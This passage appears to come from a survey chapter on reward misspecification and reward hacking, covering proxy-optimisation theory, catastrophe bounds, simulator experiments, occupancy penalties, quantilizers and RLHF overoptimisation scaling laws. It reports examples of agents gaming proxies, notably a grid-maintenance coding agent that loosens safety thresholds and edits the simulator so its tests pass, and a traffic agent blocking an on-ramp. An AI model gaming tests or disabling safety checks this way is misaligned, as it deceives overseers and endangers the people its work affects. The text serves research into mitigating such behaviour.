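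In the recommender, the worst states on the frontier have 10 of one attribute and none of the others, for a utility of 10. A proxy that includes all four attributes with ordinary weights can still do more harm than one that omits some. If the proxy gives revenue ten times the weight of each other attribute, the optimum is about 9.9 for revenue and 1 for each of the others. Its utility is 12.8, lower than the 14.1 that results from leaving out diversity and well-being.

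### Protecting the rest of the state, or updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the loss. One is to let the objective refer to the full state, so that the optimiser must leave unmentioned attributes unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, provided the proxy values the counted attributes correctly. But the optimiser needs a way to recognise attributes that nobody has listed, and the restriction can also prevent improvement. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, the original platform has no spare attention for revenue or engagement, so it stays at 16.

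The other remedy is for a person to update the proxy regularly. This cannot work with an optimiser that wastes resources, since it might destroy an unmentioned attribute for a negligible gain before anyone reacts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which reduces unmentioned attributes only as much as it must to increase the proxy. The person rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity (the extra utility per unit of resources). At the start, sensitivity is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being. Rewarding revenue and engagement improves the platform until all four sensitivities equal 1/10, at (5, 5, 5, 5). The person then has to stop the optimiser or change the proxy.

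Combining the remedies leads to the best state. If the person rewards revenue and diversity, one of the most sensitive attributes and one of the least, while the optimiser holds the other two fixed, revenue and diversity both move to 5 and utility rises to 18. If the person then rewards engagement and well-being in the same way, utility reaches 20. The person must know how the attributes trade off in the current state, but need not be able to write down the whole utility function. The optimiser must also move slowly compared with the updates to the reward and must not interfere with them.

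### Rewards that depend only on outcomes

In the recommender, harm comes from competition for limited resources. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) gives a different argument, which starts from the number of possible outcomes. The paper calls a reward consequentialist if the reward depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. Such a reward is attractive because a designer could, for instance, reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. The alternative is to judge the agent's actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people.

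The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of shutdowns, and edits the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes increase both its reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

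An agent that acted at random would be far less dangerous, because it would probably never write a change that anyone accepted. Similarly, a humanoid robot with an untrained network would fall over. Serious harm requires both enough skill to change the world a great deal and a reward that does not distinguish good changes from bad ones.

Marklund and colleagues express this contrast with two reference values:

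- The contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For the grid, it is roughly the value of today's human-run service.
- The primordial value is the expected true reward when an agent that knows the environment perfectly maximises a reward function unrelated to those preferences (the best such function, if they differ).

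They assume that the primordial value is much lower, because most arrangements a highly capable agent could produce are useless to people. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two values.

### How much information a safe reward needs

The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment. The theorem gives a lower limit on the information about the true reward that the proxy must contain for the agent's expected performance to reach the safety threshold:

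information in bits ≥ (1/p) × [ v log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w)) ].

Here v is the safety threshold, and w is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. p is the highest chance, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. A designer who describes the preferences in a fixed-length message must send at least this many bits.

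The expression in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer and therefore harder to pick out. The factor 1/p appears because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible. The proxy is like a list of outcomes the designer has checked. If only one outcome in a thousand turns out to be attainable, the list needs about a thousand safe entries before the agent is likely to find one it can use. With a shorter list, the agent usually has to choose among outcomes the designer never considered, and nearly all of those are bad.

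Marklund and colleagues also consider a simpler version where every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Suppose that one outcome in a million is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the designer wants at least an even chance of safety. In this version w is the share of safe outcomes, so the bracketed term is about 9 bits and the whole bound is about 9 million bits. That is only about a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply, although more might be needed in practice.

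Their estimate for the energy grid is far larger. An outcome is a full record of future requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound depends on the bits needed to identify some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to write one out in full. If one in a million records were safe, 20 bits would be enough to single one out. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are vastly rarer than that or p is extremely small.

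### An intermediate level of capability

If the designer cannot supply enough information, a weaker optimiser may do better. Marklund and colleagues model capability by penalising the agent for moving away from a base policy, here a random choice among the best uninformed policies. The agent then picks each of these policies with probability proportional to exp(λ × the policy's expected proxy reward), an exponential rule like the one in the garden example. A higher λ means more optimisation pressure.

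An invented version of the grid shows how an intermediate amount of pressure can be best. Suppose there are 10,000 possible changes to the code. Of these, 5,000 do nothing, 4,999 are improvements worth 1 under both rewards, and one disables the safety system, which is worth 3 under the proxy and −100 under the true reward.

| λ | Chance of disabling safety | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
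| 0 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.95% | 0.90 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 81% | 2.63 | −81 |

A little pressure mostly replaces useless changes with improvements. With more pressure, the proxy's preference for the one disastrous change outweighs its rarity.

Marklund and colleagues call their general result Goldilocks' Law. If the designer can send any positive number of bits, some proxy within that limit, optimised at some level of pressure, lets the agent do better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that some base policies sometimes turn out better than others. Their proof uses a proxy that is mostly random noise but contains a weak signal of the true reward. On average, even this proxy slightly favours the better policies, so a small increase in λ from zero raises the expected true reward.

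The result does not provide a method for finding the right optimisation pressure, and the gain may be tiny. It also concerns a suitably chosen proxy, so it may not hold for one that a designer already has. Limiting capability also rules out some of the discoveries that make outcome-based rewards attractive. Designers usually limit it with penalties or early stopping, both of which the simulator experiments test.

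### Baseline and orthogonal value

Calling an outcome catastrophic requires a scale. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible one, so it can be large even when an agent has done a lot of good. Comparison with the worst possible policy can make serious harm look small, because that policy belongs to a malicious agent that knows exactly what people hate. The usual worry is about an agent that does harm while pursuing something else. People who clear a rainforest greatly harm its animals, but less than if they had set out to torture them.

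*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) later proposed two other reference points. One is baseline value, the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent and people carry on as before. Any result below it is harmful, but that includes a robot knocking over a vase, so a definition of catastrophe also needs a measure of degree.

Orthogonal value provides one. It is the expected true return of a sequence of states that is statistically independent of the designer's preferences and comes from the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one with the shortest computer program. Performance is then catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

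value ≤ (1 − η) × baseline value + η × orthogonal value.

The degree roughly measures how much of what people have built up the agent undoes. In Minecraft, a player may have spent months building a city before an AI assistant arrives. A very short program can destroy the city by filling the world with random blocks or with air. A very short program probably can't describe the worst case, which might be a city of giant spiders for a designer with a phobia of them.

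Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a 48-by-48 grid with one square that people want to be near and another they want to avoid. The orthogonal value is 0, since a position chosen without regard to preferences is as likely to be good as bad. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from people's further progress. An agent with a return of 3.9 would therefore be catastrophic to degree 0.5.

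For the recommender, we can take the chronological feed's utility of 16 as the baseline and use a platform with zero on all four attributes as a rough stand-in for orthogonal value. The final utility of 14.1 is then catastrophic only to degree 0.12.

The new definition also corrects a weakness in the primordial value, which Marklund and colleagues used in an early version of the March paper. The primordial value relied on whether optimising an unrelated goal ends badly, which is part of what a theory of catastrophe should establish. Orthogonal value involves no agent, but it does depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description, though the argument should hold for any language in common use.

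### Which assumptions carry the argument

Both theorems assume a fixed objective. A person who keeps updating the recommender's proxy can avoid the loss, and Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could likewise keep learning preferences by asking questions and receiving feedback. They have not proved that this would prevent a catastrophe.

Both also assume an optimiser that gets as close to the proxy's maximum as the environment allows. The platform stayed better off than at the start until the proxy reached 14, only 1% below its maximum. The information bound also assumes that the agent knows its environment exactly.

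The bound also depends on the assumption that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. In practice it often does, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same reward. They argue that the bound stays large because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, but this is doubtful for broad groups. "The grid keeps running safely" covers a vast number of records, and a capable agent could almost always bring about one of them. The difficulty is then defining "safely" so that the agent cannot exploit the definition, and the theorem does not measure this difficulty.

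Sceptics of catastrophe question whether a flawed goal would be a disastrous one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that an agent which valued green tea slightly too highly would count as misaligned, though this gives no reason to expect disaster. The recommender partly supports them. If the proxy overweights revenue by 10% and is otherwise correct, the optimum has a utility of 19.98 out of 20. Small errors are not always so harmless, as the roofing firm's endless estimates showed, but anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain why the error would be large or why the environment would be so sensitive to small errors.

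Other critics challenge the claim that agents with most goals would seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) cites the philosophers Gallow and Thorstad among them, and reports that nobody yet has a satisfactory general proof of the claim. Their objection does not apply to the recommender, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument does not rely on power-seeking. As *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) notes, competition for resources is enough.

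Cross and colleagues proved that testing a proxy's average agreement with human judgement cannot completely rule out large errors when the possible states form a continuous range. A proxy can match the true values everywhere except for a very narrow spike at the worst state, which it rates best. The spike can be thin enough for the proxy to pass any such test, yet an unlimited optimiser will find it. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that this proxy is unnatural and that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require a theory of which proxies training tends to produce.

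Current systems only partly meet the assumptions. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a blog post about the work of Cross and colleagues, describes today's models as aligned once, through methods such as training on human feedback, and then deployed without further correction. This resembles a fixed objective, although developers can revise it for the next model. Current systems resemble an optimiser less closely. Developers often stop reinforcement learning early or keep the model close to its starting point, and then freeze its parameters, so a deployed model is not explicitly maximising any reward. It might still behave as if it were, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a frozen system would be safe.

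## Traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators: stronger optimisers and limits on optimisation

In the recommender and the energy grid, the modeller sets the optimiser's strength as a number. For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) instead trained real agents on flawed rewards and varied how capable the agents were. They used four environments. In a traffic simulator, the agent drives a few cars among many simulated human drivers. In a pandemic simulator, it sets lockdown rules, and in a simulator of patients with Type 1 diabetes, it controls insulin treatment. The fourth environment is the Atari game Riverraid.

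Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies for these environments, with three kinds of misspecification:

- Misweighting: the proxy counts the right things but gives them the wrong importance, for instance by charging too little for the hard acceleration that wastes fuel.
- Ontological misspecification: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
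- Scope: the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a period, as when a city has speed sensors on only part of a road.

The experiments varied agents' capability in four ways: the size of the neural network that chooses the actions, the length of training, how finely the agent can control its actions, and the amount of noise in its observations. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. With four of the nine proxies, the true reward dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold.

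A sudden drop makes sense if the harmful policy requires a skill that weaker agents lack. Likewise, the delivery robot in the garden kept to the path while it planned too poorly to find the short cut. Because tests on a weaker agent give no warning, Pan and colleagues also proposed a detection task, in which a program has to recognise a misbehaving policy by comparing it with a trusted one.

### Cars that block the on-ramp

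The clearest case is a motorway with an on-ramp, where the true reward is for short commuting times and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged into the traffic, but an agent with a larger network stopped its car on the ramp. This blocked the cars behind it, so the cars on the motorway never had to slow down.

An example with invented numbers shows why this raises the proxy reward. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and 5 on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, everyone travels at 40 km/h. If the first ramp car stops, the motorway cars travel at 60 km/h and all 5 ramp cars stand still, so the average speed is 20 × 60 / 25 = 48 km/h. The proxy is a fifth higher than if the cars had merged, even though the ramp cars never reach their destinations.

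Average speed is a sensible proxy for journey time in ordinary traffic, where faster cars mean shorter journeys. It fails only in a situation that human drivers almost never create.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds a definition of reward hacking on this observation. The definition starts from a base policy, a known and ordinary way of behaving, such as human driving. A reward function is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true value than the base policy.

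The requirement of correlation excludes reward functions that nobody would choose, such as the exact opposite of the true reward. Optimising that would be harmful, but it would be odd to call it hacking a proxy. The definition is also much less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, for whom one reversed pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable. It allows the two rewards to differ without limit where the base policy never goes. Learned rewards also fit the definition, because if the average squared error of a learned reward on the base policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 1 − ε.

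Whether a result counts as hacking depends on the base policy. The recommender's final utility of 14.1 counts as hacking if the base policy is the chronological feed, which scores 16, but not if it is the badly run platform, which scores 12. A policy can also have large regret without hacking, as long as it does no worse than the base policy.

### A lower bound on the true reward

The definition leads to a guarantee. Let the gain of a policy be the amount by which its value exceeds that of the base policy, with values expressed as a discounted average per step. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

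(true gain) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [ (proxy gain) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ].

Here σ_true and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the two rewards over the base policy's behaviour, so both gains are in comparable units. The last term is a charge for moving away from the base policy. It contains the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, each scaled to add up to 1:

χ² = Σ (η_new(s, a) − η_base(s, a))² / η_base(s, a), with the sum running over all pairs of state and action.

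Because χ² divides by the base occupancy, it is large when the new policy often does something that the base policy rarely does. With only two state-action pairs, going from an even split to 99% and 1% gives a χ² of about 0.96, while going the other way gives about 24. If the new policy does something that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

For a proxy with r = 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6. A policy that gains one standard deviation of proxy reward with a χ² of 1 gains at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations of true reward. If the same proxy gain comes with a χ² of 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the policy might be worse than the base policy.

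The proof starts with both rewards in standard units. Over the base policy's behaviour, the proxy minus r times the true reward then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the occupancy can shift the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So the proxy gain minus r times the true gain is at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

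A designer who cannot observe the true reward can therefore train an agent to maximise

proxy value − λ√χ², where λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²).

The required penalty rises from zero for a perfectly correlated proxy to nearly σ_proxy for a weakly correlated one. The bound is exactly 0 for the base policy, so a policy that maximises the bound cannot do worse than the base, but it may not do better. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed a problem in which some policy improves on the base under both rewards, yet the bound never rises above 0.

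### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

Developers of language models already use a penalty of this general kind, but it compares action probabilities rather than occupancies. In a long task, policies with similar action probabilities can have very different occupancies. Suppose that at each step the base policy has a 0.01% chance of a mistake from which the patient never recovers, and a new policy has a 1% chance. Before any mistake, the two policies' action probabilities differ by about one percentage point, but with γ = 0.99 the discounted share of time spent in the bad state is about 1% under the base policy and about 50% under the new one.

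Laidlaw and colleagues saw this in the insulin simulator, where their proxy favoured a low cost of insulin. One policy chose doses much as the base policy did, but was a little more likely to give slightly less insulin. The small reductions added up, and the patient's glucose ended far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that for a very broad class of penalties on action probabilities, however strong, there is a decision problem in which some policy scores better than the base policy on the penalised objective but has a lower true value.

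Compared with the usual Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, a χ² penalty is much stronger for behaviour that the base policy almost never shows. The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of how much more often the new policy does something than the base policy. If the new policy does something 1,000 times as often, that logarithm is about 7, while the corresponding term in the χ² divergence is 999.

Occupancies are hard to compute in a large simulator, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the new policy's states and actions from those of the base policy. Its output approximates the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's occupancy to the base policy's, and the agent loses reward wherever that ratio is high. They alternate between training this network and training the policy.

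### Results in three simulators

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a base policy for each simulator by imitation. The traffic policy imitated a standard model of human driving, the pandemic policy imitated lockdown strategies that included those of real governments, and the insulin policy imitated an existing insulin controller. They then trained agents on the proxy alone, on the proxy with various penalties and, for comparison, on the true reward. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes how an agent trained on this proxy keeps strict rules in place even when infections are low. In the insulin task, cost was the proxy and health risk was the true reward, the reverse of the task that Pan and colleagues used.

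The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. The penalty is the χ² penalty on state-action occupancy.

| Simulator | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

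All three agents ended far below the base policy without a penalty, but above it with one. In traffic and insulin, the penalised agent achieved about 85% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward, compared with only 11% in the pandemic simulator.

A χ² penalty on action probabilities did nearly as well in traffic, at −1.29, but ended slightly below the base policy in the other two simulators. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that answers single prompts, because its answer doesn't affect which prompt it gets. In a test with such a model, the χ² penalty brought the score to 16.94 and the KL penalty to 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base model and 9.16 for a model trained with no penalty.

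These results use the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues picked by looking at the true reward. A designer who needs a proxy can't do that, and the results depend heavily on the strength. In traffic, a quarter of the best strength gave −54.35, hardly better than no penalty. In the insulin simulator, five times the best strength gave −113.3, which is worse than the base policy. An exact penalty of that strength should have kept the agent closer to the base policy, so the poor result probably came from errors in the estimated occupancies or from unstable training.

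### Optimising for the worst correlated reward

The penalty protects an agent that follows one particular proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. Any of them could be the true reward, so they train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst one. (Minimax regret, another rule for the same uncertainty, would compare the agent with the best policy for each possible reward.)

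They found a formula for the worst case. If g is the policy's proxy gain in standard units, its worst possible true gain, also in standard units, is

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

The formula splits the policy's departure from the base into a part that raises the proxy and a remainder, and only the remainder lowers the guaranteed gain. In the earlier example with r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1, the whole departure raises the proxy, so the guaranteed gain is 0.8 instead of 0.5. When χ² is 4, the two bounds are almost equal, at −0.24 and −0.25.

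Liu, Sun and Zheng compared their method with the occupancy penalty in the same simulators, but their traffic figures are on a different scale from those above. The worst-case columns are in standard deviations of reward, with the base policy at 0.

| Simulator | Base policy | Occupancy penalty | Robust method | Worst case, penalty | Worst case, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
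| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |

The two methods performed similarly on the true reward. The robust method did slightly better in two simulators and worse in traffic. In the pandemic simulator, the agent with the occupancy penalty fell below the base policy, so it was reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. This was partly because the network that estimates occupancies had trained too little. When that network was trained for longer, the agent with the same penalty scored −11.06.

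The robust method has by far the best worst-case gains, but they are still negative. Keeping the base policy gives a worst-case gain of 0, so by this measure, not training at all would have been better. An exact solution could never do worse than 0, so training stopped well short of the best robust policy.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, which rules out many implausible rewards. Its worst-case gain was 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulator, where it also had the best true reward of any method, at −9.90. The guarantee is weakest when the proxy omits features of the true reward, such as political cost. When the worst case could also depend on those features, the gains became losses of 0.12 in traffic and 0.17 in the pandemic simulator.

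Both methods need a value for r. The early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues similarly needs a limit on the angle between the two rewards, and r is the cosine of such an angle when each state and action is weighted by how often the base policy visits it. Liu, Sun and Zheng chose r by the worst-case result, which doesn't require the true reward. This worked in traffic, where they chose 0.3, but with little margin for error. Agents trained with r at 0.3 or 0.4 beat the base policy, while those trained with the other values they tried from 0.1 to 0.8 did worse than it.

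### Quantilizers

Another way to stay near a base policy is to use a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 and Laidlaw and colleagues list among the alternatives to their penalty. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's possible plans by proxy reward, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to each plan's probability under the base policy.

Restricting the choice to a fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining plan by 1/q and reduces the others to zero. Each plan's contribution to the expected harm therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/q, and so does the total. If one in 10,000 base plans is disastrous and q is 0.01, the chance of disaster is at most one in 100. The bound requires no correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and it holds even if the proxy ranks every disaster first.

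The invented energy grid is such a case, because the proxy ranks the one disastrous change out of 10,000 above all the improvements.

| q | Chance of disabling safety | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 1% | −0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | −100 |

The best result is 0.98, compared with at most about 0.62 for the exponential rule in the earlier version of this example. A quantilizer does better because it ignores differences in score within the top fraction, so an extreme score doesn't make a plan there any more likely to be chosen.

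To choose q, the designer still has to estimate the base policy's expected harm, h. If the most expected harm the designer will accept is c, q must be at least h/c. The designer also has to apply the method to whole plans, because an agent that picks from the top tenth of actions at each of ten steps could make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base policy.

### Charging for changes to the world

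An impact penalty subtracts from the agent's proxy reward according to how much the world differs from what it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

Suppose the flowerbed holds five plants. Crossing it makes six changes, because the robot tramples all five plants and delivers the parcel. Taking the path makes one change, the delivery. With a charge of c per change, crossing is worth 9 − 6c, taking the path is worth 7 − c and staying at the gate is worth 0. The robot therefore takes the path for any charge between 0.4 and 7, even though nobody specified that flowers matter, and stays at the gate for any charge above 7.

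The range is wide here because the harmful route makes many more changes than the useful one. Counting changes would not distinguish a harmful route from a useful one in a task that consists of changing things, such as clearing a garden. Alexander Turner and colleagues instead developed a measure of how much an action alters the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Any such measure can also discourage welcome changes, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy did when it held the recommender's unmentioned attributes fixed.

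Inaction can be an unsafe reference point for an impact penalty. A car that stands still on an on-ramp blocks traffic, but the penalty would not discourage this because the car is doing nothing. An insulin controller that does nothing leaves a patient with Type 1 diabetes untreated. In both cases, ordinary competent behaviour is a better reference.

### How the base policy limits the gains

A limit on how far an agent may depart from a base policy restricts good departures as well as bad ones. If one in a million plans from the base policy contains a valuable discovery, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan. The occupancy penalty, in its exact form, rules out any action that the base policy never takes in a given state, however useful.

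The base policy therefore has to be good, and varied enough to include behaviour better than its average. A small test by Laidlaw and colleagues meets both conditions. A robot waters tomatoes on a grid, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered. For the base policy, they trained a robot on the true reward and then made it act at random 10% of the time. It scored 5.86. The agent with the χ² occupancy penalty scored 9.17, higher than the 8.54 of an agent trained on the true reward. It mostly had to stop making the random mistakes, and the base policy already provided many examples of acting without them.

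The results are less favourable in the pandemic simulator. An agent trained on the true reward scored −2.65, which shows that much better strategies exist, but the penalised agent stayed close to the lockdowns it imitated. Good strategies may be too different from those examples. A more varied base policy would let the agent use a wider range of strategies, but it would also include more harmful behaviour that the proxy could reward.

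If the base policy is poor, it may be better to correct the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports experiments on versions of the same tasks, some with weaker base policies. The method trains an agent on the proxy and collects preferences between the agent's runs and those of the base policy. It uses these preferences to learn a correction to add to the proxy, which mainly lowers rewards that were too high, then repeats the process. The base policy serves only as a comparison, so the agent can move far from it. The method outperformed the base policy in every environment and did at least as well as the divergence penalties, even when the base policy was a randomly initialised network.

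This approach does need someone to judge the runs. In these experiments, a program generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random error. A person judging the insulin controller's runs would have to compare two treatment records of 5,760 steps each.

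## Language models and coding agents: rewards from preference models and automated tests

People can compare two answers to a question much faster than two insulin records. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between replies, as Ibarz and colleagues did with game clips, and then train the language model to write replies that score higher. The reward model's score is the proxy reward, and the true reward is what the developers want from a reply.

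If each reply gets a single score, the MDP has one step. The state is the prompt, the action is the whole reply, and the run ends with the score. Alternatively, each token (a word or part of a word) can be a separate action. The state is then the prompt plus the reply so far, and the reward is zero until the reply is complete. The return is the same either way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, so any set of comparisons covers almost none of them.

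A coding agent takes many steps. The state includes the files on its machine and the record of its work so far, an action is a command or an edit, and the computer determines what happens next. The reward usually comes at the end, from automated tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests are objective but narrow. They check the result, not how the agent reached it, so a sound solution and a lucky or fabricated one can earn the same reward. The agent may also be able to change the files or logs that the scoring program reads, which a chatbot writing a single reply cannot do.

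### A model in place of the people

Human judgements are expensive, so for years nobody had carefully measured how the true reward changes as a language model's proxy reward rises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 pairs of replies labelled by the gold model. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

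They optimised using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the new policy had moved from the initial one by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm.

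With the initial model's gold score set to 0, the average gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α measures how fast the score rises at first, and β how fast the proxy becomes misleading. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gain of α²/(4β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

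With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives these figures:

| Replies to choose from (n) | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment with n up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well.

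Larger proxy models gave higher peaks. More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. In the simulators of Pan and colleagues, by contrast, agents with larger networks often did worse on the true reward. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, neither capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models that can do so.

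Averages hide a lot of variation between prompts. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten replies, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a confused sentence about a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the right answer. The gold model therefore also makes mistakes, and the experiment doesn't measure any gap between its scores and what people want.

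### Why the score falls

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain a fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean 0. Then

expected true score = proxy score × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of true score, but the true score never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline in true score to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length long after it stops helping.

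In their experiments, a KL penalty did not raise the gold score available at a given divergence and had the same effect as stopping early, though they suspected that other training settings might change this. They also considered collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the proxy. In theory, if α and β stay constant and the training covers the same total distance in k rounds, this raises the final score by βd log k. They did not test this prediction.

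Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices. Using GPT-4's judgments as a substitute for the true reward, it found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not stop the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

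Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far one can safely optimise with a given amount of data. In their model, the true rewards of possible replies are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all replies is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

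σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K exceeds the logarithm, this limit stops rising, however far the policy moves. Collecting more comparisons raises the limit only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by about 40%.

To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy equal to the expected true reward given the comparisons. This proxy gives an average score to any reply for which the comparisons provide no information, and optimising it harder never lowers the expected true reward. So a shortage of data does not by itself cause the expected true reward to fall. A fall requires a reward model that gives high scores to replies for which there is little evidence, as ordinary reward models evidently do.

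They tested the prediction about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M fitted the peak gold score much better (R² = 0.992) than M itself did (0.571). Plain log M fitted almost as well (0.990), though the square root's advantage was clearer for the largest proxy. They selected or reweighted sampled replies and did not train a policy, so the result has yet to be checked for reinforcement learning.

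### Agents that game their tests

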